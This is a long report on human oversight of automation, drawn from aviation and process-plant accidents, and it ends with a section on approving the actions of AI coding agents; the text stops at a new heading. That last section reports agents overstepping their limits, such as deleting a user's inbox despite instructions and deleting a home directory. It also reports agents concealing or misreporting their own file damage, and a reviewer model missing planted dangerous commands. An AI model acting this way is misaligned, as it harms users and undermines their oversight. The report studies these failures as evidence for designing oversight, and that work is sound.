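| 0:31 | At about 37,000 feet, with the left airspeed display correct again | The other pilot has asked for a descent, but the corrections are too small |
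| 0:46 | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | The flying pilot applies full power and raises the nose again |
| About 1:00 | Near its peak of 38,000 feet, with the displayed speeds in agreement | The flying pilot keeps raising the nose |
| 1:37 | Falling through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| 4:23 | Hits the sea | |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned a stall.

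The pilot took the controls almost immediately, which was an excellent takeover by the measure researchers use for drivers, but the crew did not understand the situation. They had much less time to act usefully than the more than four minutes they seem to have had, because the aircraft left its safe range of flight within a minute. After about two minutes, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the problem could perhaps have saved it.

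The cockpit alerts and displays were little help to the pilots. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The screen listed a series of failures, but no message indicated that the airspeed readings were unreliable. The flight director, which should have been off, at times showed that the nose should go up. The stall warning was even worse, because its designers had made it ignore its sensors at measured speeds below 60 knots, so it fell silent when the stall was deepest. When the pilot did lower the nose, the speed rose and the warning came back. At least twice he apparently responded by pulling up, which silenced it again.

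French investigators thought other crews could have been confused in the same way. In 17 similar incidents, crews had rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many had distrusted the stall warning. The two co-pilots had never practised that procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The crew were supposed to steady the aircraft and then work out what was wrong. The investigators found that these defences had failed together, because the crew never steadied the aircraft and so had no chance to work out the problem.

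Casner and colleagues later gave their 16 pilots a comparable fault in which every airspeed display was wrong, and 15 followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, as the Air France pilot should have done, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning between 4 and 13 times. The experimenters had disabled the messages that identify instrument failures and told the second pilot not to offer advice, so a normal crew would probably do better. Still, these pilots were experienced, and they were flying an experiment in daylight with no fear of dying.

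### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

In the Air France accident, the automation disconnected and left the crew to fly the plane, whereas on the Boeing 737 MAX the crew had to stop the automation. The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added a program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push it down. MCAS acted if either of two sensors showed that the wings were meeting the air too steeply. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but it would act again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

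Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the company assumed pilots would readily recognise the problem, need no exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised. Based on these assumptions, which were in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

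The classification determines how reliable a system has to be. As a rule of thumb, regulators accept a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. Suppose a false activation would destroy the aircraft unless the crew stopped it. Classifying it as major is then safe only if crews fail to stop it no more than once in 10,000 times. The failure rate assumed in SPAR-H is one in 1,000 even for pressing a button in normal conditions.

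Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the horizontal tail surface that pushes the nose down. In a real sensor failure, the control column would also shake to warn of a stall, and messages would appear because the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to recognise several problems at once, rather than the single one in the tests.

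Three crews met the real failure:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew found the switches that cut off the electric trim, which MCAS used. The captain turned the trim back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. They flew the rest of the way by trimming manually and landed safely.
- The next crew to fly that aircraft countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes but did not fully counter its last few actions. All 189 people on board died.
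- An Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cut-off switches in March 2019, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. They apparently turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

The Ethiopian Airlines crash is especially discouraging because telling crews what to do was not enough to prevent it. The FAA had ordered an expanded procedure for this failure four months earlier, after the Lion Air crash.

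The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots with all the alerts a failure would cause, to develop validated methods for doing so, and to require displays that show crews what to do first. It did not call for removing pilots from such safety assessments. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that existing methods of assessing human error were unsatisfactory. Mica Endsley, a specialist in human factors, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that an international review of the MAX's certification had also found that the subject was neglected.

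Boeing also revised MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once for each high reading, so safety depends much less on how quickly a pilot responds.

### The accidents that did not happen

Accidents are a biased sample of what pilots do. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues point out in NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019) that airlines and regulators collect large amounts of data on failures but almost none on the behaviour behind routine successes. Analysts blame human error for up to 80% of accidents. Because that figure leaves out the accidents pilots prevented, it doesn't justify some people's conclusion that aircraft would be safer without pilots.

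Observers on normal flights have supplied part of the missing evidence. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the FAA, reported that pilots dealt with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of these flights. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), from the North American pilots' union ALPA, combines this figure with the worldwide jet record for 2007 to 2016, about 629,000 successful flights per accident, and concludes that pilots intervened more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed.

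Many malfunctions are minor, and the aircraft would have landed safely if nobody had touched anything, so this does not mean that pilots prevented 157,000 accidents. In 629,000 flights, pilots handle about 126,000 malfunctions. Suppose that removing the pilots would prevent every accident involving human error, or 0.8 accidents over the same flights. Pilots would still prevent more accidents than they help to cause if more than one in 157,000 of those malfunctions would have led to an accident without them. If the true share were one in 10,000, they would prevent about 13 accidents and help to cause 0.8.

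Nobody knows the true share, and better automation would reduce it. The 80% also includes mistakes by people other than pilots. But the threshold is so low that pilots very probably make today's airliners safer. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally that the variability of human behaviour, which designers usually try to suppress, is indispensable. Gilb conceded something similar when he called common sense one of people's strong points.

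This evidence concerns what people do after an aircraft shows that something is wrong. It is much less informative about how well they notice errors that produce no warning, and noticing those errors is often the overseer's main task.

Successful recoveries can also hide a danger. Before the Air France crash, other crews had lost their airspeed displays without straying far from their flight path. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities therefore thought the procedure for this failure was enough, although crews were hardly using it. The first Lion Air crew solved the MCAS problem but did not record the continuous stall warning or their use of the cut-off switches in the aircraft's log, so the next crew had to work out the problem for themselves.

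### Why flying is safe with people in it

Practice is part of the explanation. A pilot who makes 200 flights a year and meets a malfunction on one in five deals with about 40 a year. Bainbridge expected frequent alarms to keep operators in practice, and in the cockpit they probably do. Simulators add failures that most pilots never meet in service, but the training can cover the wrong version of a failure, as it had for the crew of Air France 447, which crashed.

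The second pilot shares the work and catches errors. One pilot can fly while the other looks for the fault, provided that somebody is actually watching the flight path. Written procedures set out this division of labour, so the pilots don't have to invent it in an emergency. Air traffic controllers provide another check. In the flights that Dismukes and Berman studied, someone caught 25 of 33 coordination failures between crews and controllers, a much higher share than for most other kinds of deviation.

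Pilots also tend to have more time than drivers. Many failures seven miles above the ground leave minutes for a second or third attempt at recovery. Pilots don't have that much time near the ground, and even at high altitude a crew can use it up quickly, as the Air France crew did.

Finally, airlines learn from events that harmed nobody. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976, and observers like Berman ride along on ordinary flights. Acting on these lessons can be slow. Air France had already decided to replace its airspeed probes, but it modified its first aircraft only two days before the crash.

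It is hard to say how much each of these contributes, because engines, navigation and warning systems improved over the same decades. But airline safety is not evidence that human oversight will work when one person, working alone, approves an AI agent's actions without a simulator or a practised procedure.

### Who overrides whom

Pilots who receive conflicting instructions from a controller and an automated system in the last half minute before a collision have no time to work out which is right. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller, working alone at two stations, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The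 Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction and the Boeing's crew followed their system's, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the first automatic instructions, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

The controller didn't know which instructions the collision-avoidance systems had given the crews. The rules had not made it clear enough whether pilots should follow the system or the controller when the two conflicted, although two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in similar circumstances the year before. The systems on the two aircraft exchange signals so that they direct the crews in opposite directions, and they protect both aircraft best if both crews obey. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization required pilots to follow the system even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

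This rule settles who decides, but a pilot still has to carry out the decision, normally within about five seconds. Since 2009, Airbus has had an autopilot that can follow the instruction itself.

Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with a system that acts automatically to avoid crashes into the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft dived toward the ground while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive while the pilot was unconscious and could not have followed an instruction on a display.

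Pilots have the final say as long as they are able to override the system. Its designers also made it wait until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This delay keeps false alarms rare in low-level flying, where a system that often took over unnecessarily could be dangerous and pilots would soon switch it off.

The original MCAS also acted by itself and let pilots override it, but the two systems differ in what happens if the pilot does nothing. The fighter's system acts briefly when inaction would almost certainly be fatal, so an absent or confused pilot is usually safer with it. MCAS could act repeatedly on one false reading, and the aircraft was then in danger if the pilot was absent or confused.

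## Alarms and operator response in process plants

A control-room operator in a refinery, a chemical works or a nuclear plant is a human on the loop. Automatic controllers hold hundreds of temperatures, pressures and levels near their targets. The operator follows the process on screens, changes the targets, starts and stops equipment, and sends colleagues to check what the instruments don't show. Alarms signal deviations, so the operator isn't expected to notice every one unaided. This removes much of the vigilance problem, but the operator then depends on alarms that people have to choose, set and maintain.

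The industry defines an alarm as a sound or visual signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response, according to Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands. A message that requires no response is not an alarm, though many control systems present it as one. Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. The operator has to find the alarm on a list, acknowledge it (which stops the noise but changes nothing in the plant), work out the cause, act, and check that the plant responds.

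Suppose the level in a tank rises by 1% a minute, the operator needs 10 minutes to respond, and the inlet valve takes 2 minutes to close. To prevent an overflow, the alarm has to sound at 88% or lower. An alarm set at 98% leaves only the 2 minutes the valve needs, and no time for the operator to respond. But if the level often passes 88% in normal operation, the alarm will keep sounding when nothing is wrong, and the operator will learn to ignore it.

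The ten minutes also have to allow for whatever else the operator is doing. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) points out that the operator is almost always doing other tasks when an alarm sounds, and that nobody can predict what state the rest of the process will be in.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost so much cooling water that part of its core melted. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water boils into steam that drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with steam at the top, keeps the reactor's water at the right pressure. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve on the pressurizer opens.

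The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m., when the pumps that supplied the steam generators stopped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed what followed.

| Time since the pumps stopped | Plant | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| First seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps start, but closed valves hold back their water. The relief valve opens and the reactor shuts itself down | See that the pumps are running but miss two lights for the closed valves |
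| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open | See its indicator light go out and assume that it has closed |
| 2 minutes | Emergency cooling starts by itself, at about 1,000 gallons a minute | |
| About 4½ minutes | The reactor is losing water, but the level in the pressurizer rises | Stop one emergency cooling pump and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 8 minutes | Water reaches the steam generators | Find the closed valves and open them |
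| 1 hour 13 minutes to 1 hour 41 minutes | The main coolant pumps shake because steam has mixed with the water | Switch them off |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops | Close a backup valve next to the relief valve |

The relief valve's light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. No instrument on the panel showed the valve's actual position. One of the two feedwater lights was behind a maintenance tag, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

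The operators cut the emergency cooling because a correct reading of the water level in the pressurizer led them to think the reactor had too much water, when it had far too little. No instrument measured the level in the reactor itself, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer. That normally works, but this time there was a hole at the top of the pressurizer, and water and steam rose toward it while the reactor emptied. Their training had stressed that they must never let the pressurizer fill completely, because they would lose control of the pressure. The core still needed cooling because radioactive decay continued to heat it after the chain reaction had stopped.

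Other instruments contradicted this diagnosis. The reactor's pressure was falling, and the pipe behind the relief valve was hotter than it should have been with the valve shut. But that valve or another had been leaking slightly for weeks, so a hot pipe seemed normal to the operators. They had believed the first explanation for two hours when someone suggested closing the backup valve, apparently a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift.

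More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed them fell more than two hours behind. Even on ordinary days the panel was a poor guide to what was wrong, because at least 52 alarms were always lit, according to a shift supervisor's testimony to the President's Commission.

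Other investigators blamed operator error. The commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not consider this the fundamental cause. It also blamed the training, the procedures and the control room. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake, cutting the emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at low power, so the fuel survived. Engineers at the manufacturer asked for clearer instructions to operators, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

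The operators missed the stuck valve, but their worse mistake was cutting the emergency cooling. For an overseer, this counts as a false alarm, because they overrode a correct automatic action. A false alarm can be more dangerous than a miss when the automatic action is itself a safeguard, yet calculations of what a human check is worth often count false alarms as only a modest amount of delay and lost work.

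### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, lightning storms upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none seriously. The HSE's investigators found that a valve at the outlet of one column was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the column and could leave only through the relief system, which led to the flare. A drum in that system filled, and liquid then broke a corroded pipe that was meant to carry gas.

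In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Just reading and acknowledging the alarms would have taken all of that time. The control system gave 87% of its 2,040 alarms high priority, so the priorities were almost no help in choosing which to read first.

Fewer alarms in those minutes might have made the overfull drum easier to notice, but by then the operators had been misreading the plant for hours. They needed to know that more liquid was entering the column than leaving it, so the investigators recommended displays that give an overview of the process, including how much material goes in and comes out. This could have revealed the shut valve even though the valve's own indicator was wrong.

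After the explosion, the investigators also recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, repeats this advice, which is nearly the same as Gilb's second law.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

The accident at Milford Haven led British regulators and companies to set numerical targets for alarms. The best-known are in *Alarm Systems*, a guide that the equipment users' association EEMUA first published in 1999. According to Human Factors 101, the guide recommends no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The operators at Milford Haven got about 25 times as many alarms as the second target allows.

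The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. At ten alarms a minute, operators abandon the alarm list, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry.

A low average alarm rate can hide an alarm flood. A plant that produces no alarms for 23 hours and 50 minutes and 140 in the remaining ten minutes meets the steady-state target for the day, but its operator would probably have stopped reading the alarm list when it mattered. Operators can also get used to a steady stream of alarms. At Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, where an explosion killed two workers in 1998, operators dealt with at least 300 alarms a day and had come to accept running the plant with alarms active as normal.

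Some excess alarms are easy to eliminate. HPOG mentions a plant where nine alarms caused 85% of all alarm activity, so repairing or removing those nine would have left only 15 of every 100 alarms. Alarm floods are harder to prevent, because one failed pump can push dozens of pressures, flows and levels past their limits, correctly triggering an alarm for each. Engineers can program the system to show only the first alarm in such a group, or to suppress alarms from equipment that is out of service, but they have to be sure that this doesn't hide an alarm with a different cause.

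The fourth edition of EEMUA's guide came out in November 2024. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the new edition updates the terminology to match current standards and adds material on remote sites. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) also has sections on operator response times and on how much credit a company may take for an alarm.

### How much credit an operator gets

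Engineers in the process industries usually decide that with layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA. They estimate how often something will start to go wrong, and multiply this by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. Suppose a faulty controller would overfill a vessel once in ten years, an operator fails to respond properly to one high-level alarm in 10, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. The expected frequency of an accident is

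0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. If the company accepts no more than one in 100,000 years, it needs another tenfold reduction, perhaps from an automatic shutdown. With a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the operator, the same calculation would have indicated that the vessel was safe enough already. The figure for the operator can therefore decide whether the company buys the automatic system.

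HSE gives 1 in 10 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. The lowest figure it accepts is 1 in 100, and only if the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether an alarm qualifies for one LOPA credit, which is a failure probability of 0.1. The tool does not cover claims of two credits.

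The 1 in 10 figure also applies only under certain conditions. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* lists four: the safeguard must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. Engineers commonly also require a clear signal, a simple, documented action and at least ten minutes to respond. An alarm that uses the same sensor as the controller is not independent, because a false reading that misleads the controller will also keep the alarm silent.

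A second alarm for the same operator does not normally count as a second safeguard because both alarms depend on the same person to respond. A second reviewer who depends on the first adds little protection for the same reason.

The credit also has to cover the equipment. If the sensor and the valve each fail 2% of the time, an operator who fails 10% of the time gives a total of

1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.136

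To keep the total failure probability at 10%, the operator can fail no more than about 6% of the time. A company that assigns 0.1 to the operator alone and leaves out hardware failures overstates the protection.

If a company claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the operator as part of a safety instrumented system, which brings in the stricter standard for automatic protection. EEMUA's conditions for such alarms, as HSE summarises them, are these:

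- The alarm is independent of the process control system and of other alarms, unless those also meet safety standards.
- The written response is simple, obvious and always the same, and the operator has trained in it.
- The alarm has the highest priority, looks different from the others and stays in view as long as it is active.
- The company has stated and verified its claims about the operator's workload and performance.

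At Three Mile Island, the training and the signals would not have met several of these conditions. Requiring the same response every time also excludes much of what people mean by human judgement. An operator earns the highest credit for performing one rehearsed action when one light comes on, a task engineers could often automate.

### Minimum times in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators are stricter about time. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors, in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), that a plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes after the safety system starts. European regulators use the same figure for reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

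The European rule counts time from the event that causes the fault, while Britain's ONR counts it from when the operator gets an indication that the safety system is needed. If the instruments take five minutes to detect a fault, ONR's rule gives the operator five minutes more.

Suppose that operators need 12 minutes to diagnose a fault and 5 minutes to start a pump, which must be running within 40 minutes of the first indication. They would probably finish in 17 minutes. The designer must assume that they turn to the pump only after 30 minutes and finish after 35, which is still within the limit, so the design passes. If the limit were 25 minutes, the operators would probably still meet it, but the design would fail and the pump should start automatically. If diagnosis took 38 minutes, the designer would have to use 38 instead of 30, and the design would fail the 40-minute limit because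 the pump would not be running until 43 minutes.

ONR allows exceptions to the 30-minute principle. A crane driver who is already controlling a load may get credit for a much faster response, because the signal is clear, the possible faults are few and the right action is always to stop. For a new plant, ONR expects designers to follow the principle as far as is reasonably practicable. The owner of an older plant that relies on faster action has to justify doing so with an analysis of the task, unambiguous alarms, simple actions, regular training and a margin of time.

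Operators may take useful actions during the half hour, such as starting a safety system before it starts automatically or repairing one that has failed. But they should not be able to switch off or weaken a correctly working system while a protection signal still requires it. At Three Mile Island, this restriction would have kept the emergency cooling running for as long as the pressure was low enough to require it.

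The same restriction would have been disastrous on the 737 MAX, where the pilots had to stop an automatic system acting on a false reading. Locking people out makes sense only if the automatic action is very likely to be right or does little harm when wrong. Adding cooling water to a reactor that doesn't need it causes problems, but usually smaller ones than withholding it from one that does.

### Measured limits and round numbers

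The half hour is a convention. ONR states that it is not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would vary by event and plant. It is meant to make designers provide safety systems large enough to work without operators just after a sudden fault, when operators face many alarms, understand little of what is happening, and are most likely to err.

Under the American Nuclear Society's older criteria, designers of one type of reactor could count on a single operator action after about 7 minutes for fairly common events, 14 for infrequent ones and 26 for the rarest accidents. GlobalSpec's summary of that earlier edition describes such times as minimum values for design, not as predictions of how fast operators will act. The society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024) puts more weight on calculating and validating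 the time for each action.

NRC's *Item B-17* records that in 1978 the agency began studying whether it needed a time limit of its own, and that it commissioned task analyses and simulator studies. To judge whether more automation was worth the money, its staff assumed that practised operators fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early phase and once in 1,000 later, and that automatic controls fail once in 10,000. They admitted that a better analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without a new requirement, because operators by then had better training, simulators of their own plants, and emergency procedures based on symptoms.

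Symptom-based procedures are a response to misdiagnosis. Operators following them keep pressure, water level and cooling within limits whatever caused the fault, so they can protect the core without knowing which valve has stuck.

Simulator tests show why no single response time suits every fault. In the Halden tests, 14 crews had to find and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. They took about 10 to 21 minutes when the signs were plain and about 20 to 45 minutes when a second fault masked the rupture. Thirty minutes is more than enough for the plain fault, but a designer who relied on it alone would have counted on a few crews too early when the rupture was masked. ONR's rule allows for this by letting evidence of slow responses lengthen the assumed time, though evidence of fast ones normally can't shorten it.

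The 1 in 10 failure rate for alarm response is also a convention, and HSE explicitly leaves open what reliability a company should assign to its operators. Simulator studies have had too few crews to settle the figure, so a cautious round number is reasonable. If a company assumes 10% and the true rate is 3%, it has bought a shutdown system it may not have needed. If it assumes 1% and the true rate is 10%, accidents will be ten times as frequent as it expects.

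ONR's 2024 guide kept the 30-minute figure, and ONR is now consulting on a new edition of the principles behind it. In the draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), ONR tells inspectors to look for an overall balance of safety instead of applying each principle rigidly. It also expects plant owners who use AI to write parts of a safety case, the document that justifies the plant's safety, to oversee the result appropriately, but gives no figure for how reliable that oversight has to be.

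### Automatic shutdown

ONR wants automatic protection for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. The process industries use two main kinds of automatic protection, trips and interlocks. A trip detects that a measurement has passed a set limit and brings the plant to a safe state, for example by closing the fuel valves. An interlock blocks a dangerous action unless set conditions hold, for example by keeping a reactor vessel closed while it is still under pressure.

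Standards sort these systems into safety integrity levels (SIL) by their probability of failure on demand.

| Safeguard | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Operator's response to an alarm, typical | 1 in 10 |
| Operator's response to an alarm, at best | 1 in 100 |
| Automatic system, SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| Automatic system, SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic system, SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

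Engineers reach the better levels partly by using several sensors. If a trip acts when any two of three sensors agree, and each sensor independently fails to detect the danger 1% of the time, the three together fail about 0.03% of the time (3 × 0.01²). One faulty sensor also can't shut down the plant by itself, which is useful because needless shutdowns cost money and restarting a plant has risks.

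A trip can be broken for months without anyone noticing, since it does nothing on a normal day. If it fails at an average rate λ per year and technicians test it every T years, the chance that it is broken when the plant needs it is roughly

λ × T / 2

A trip that fails once in 50 years and is tested annually has a 1% chance of not working when it is needed. If the company tests the same trip only every five years, the chance rises to 5%.

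In December 2005, at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a level gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. The alarms used the same gauge, so they did not sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but staff had not fitted the padlock that kept its test lever in the working position, apparently because they did not understand what the padlock was for. The tank overflowed, and the explosion injured more than 40 people. The switch was meant to work without an operator's attention, but people had to install and test it properly beforehand. Technicians can do that work when there is no emergency, and a colleague can repeat the test the next day.

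## Approving the actions of AI agents

Makers of AI agents have mostly relied on asking the user, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do on a computer. A
 trip can shut down a plant without asking anyone because an engineer can specify which pressure is too high. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026. Fifteen asked the user to approve actions while the agent worked. Sixteen let the user limit where the agent could act, for instance to one folder, and 14 let the user write rules for it.

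Most of the evidence concerns agents that write software. A language model proposes an action, and a program around the model, called the harness, either carries it out or stops to ask. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user of such an agent can usually do one of four things:

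- approve the action once
- approve it and tell the agent not to ask about similar actions again
- refuse it
- switch the prompts off, so that the agent does everything without asking

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user wanted to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it for the result. One option was to approve and not be asked again for "sed -i", a command that edits files directly. This option named the command but not the file the user wanted to edit.

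An agent told to ask before acting may still act without asking unless its harness enforces the instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how an AI safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

### How this differs from a cockpit or a control room

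Pilots and control-room operators are paid to watch a system, but the user of an agent has other work, which approval prompts interrupt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who said that the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". One prompt every 10 seconds is sixty times the alarm rate the EEMUA guide recommends for a control room in steady operation. Most prompts would not count as alarms in a refinery, because they report nothing abnormal and the right answer is nearly always yes.

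A good alarm has one documented response, but an agent can propose anything the computer can do. The user therefore has no procedure to follow and must work out the likely effect of each proposed action.

The text of the command may not reveal that effect. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs "cargo build", an ordinary command for building a program, on a project that depends on a malicious package. The build secretly reads the user's login key and changes the command line's settings, but the prompt shows only "cargo build". In a case from their collection, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde. The command line treats an unprotected tilde as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead. Reading the command more carefully would have helped an expert in the second case, but it would not have helped anyone in the first.

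The user does have two advantages. First, the harness waits for an answer, so the user has no deadline like those that drivers and traders fail to meet. Users miss bad actions because they fail to notice or judge them correctly, not because they are too slow. Second, the user knows what they wanted. Wang and colleagues consider this the main reason to keep people involved, because a request such as "fix this bug" omits a lot, and no model can recover information that the user never gave it.

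### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because if one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect overseer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

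Claude Code can show the user a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans. People evidently do read what they are asked to approve, and object to it, when it is about their own project and they can understand it. But approving a good plan doesn't protect them from a bad command later.

To test whether people catch harmful commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

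Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a language model that judges each action in place of the user. The reviewer blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Having both check every command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

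If the overseer of the machine with 10 harmful actions a day missed the same share as these testers, between eight and nine would get through daily, instead of the one that a 10% miss rate implies. Real users may do better, because the testers were working in someone else's test environment and would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Anthropic was also testing a feature it wanted to make the default, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Still, these objections would have to account for the large gap between a miss rate of 86% and one of 10%.

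The automated reviewer performs worse on real errors than on planted ones. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote at the time that the feature was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action by hand. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. This supports Wang and colleagues' point about unstated wishes, since the user would have known that they had not agreed.

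Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making automated review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The user goes back to approving actions if the reviewer blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Wang and colleagues had argued in the spring that people were indispensable partly because no system in use relied on a language model alone to decide what was safe, but that reason is now much weaker.

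By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. Almost half of active users had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed a whole programming language, such as Python, which lets the agent do nearly anything.

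### Damage to files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from the issue pages of software projects. The reports included confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and flaws that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the whole set, and then checked its labels.

Among the 207 reports of harm or attacks, 44% involved overwritten or corrupted files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account of events. A user who relies on the agent to report its own mistakes will therefore often not learn about them.

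Problems with user review contributed to the failures in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to decide (six reports involved both). The collection can't show how well approval prompts work overall, because users who refuse a bad command have no damage to report. Accident statistics have the same gap when they leave out the accidents that pilots prevented.

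### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

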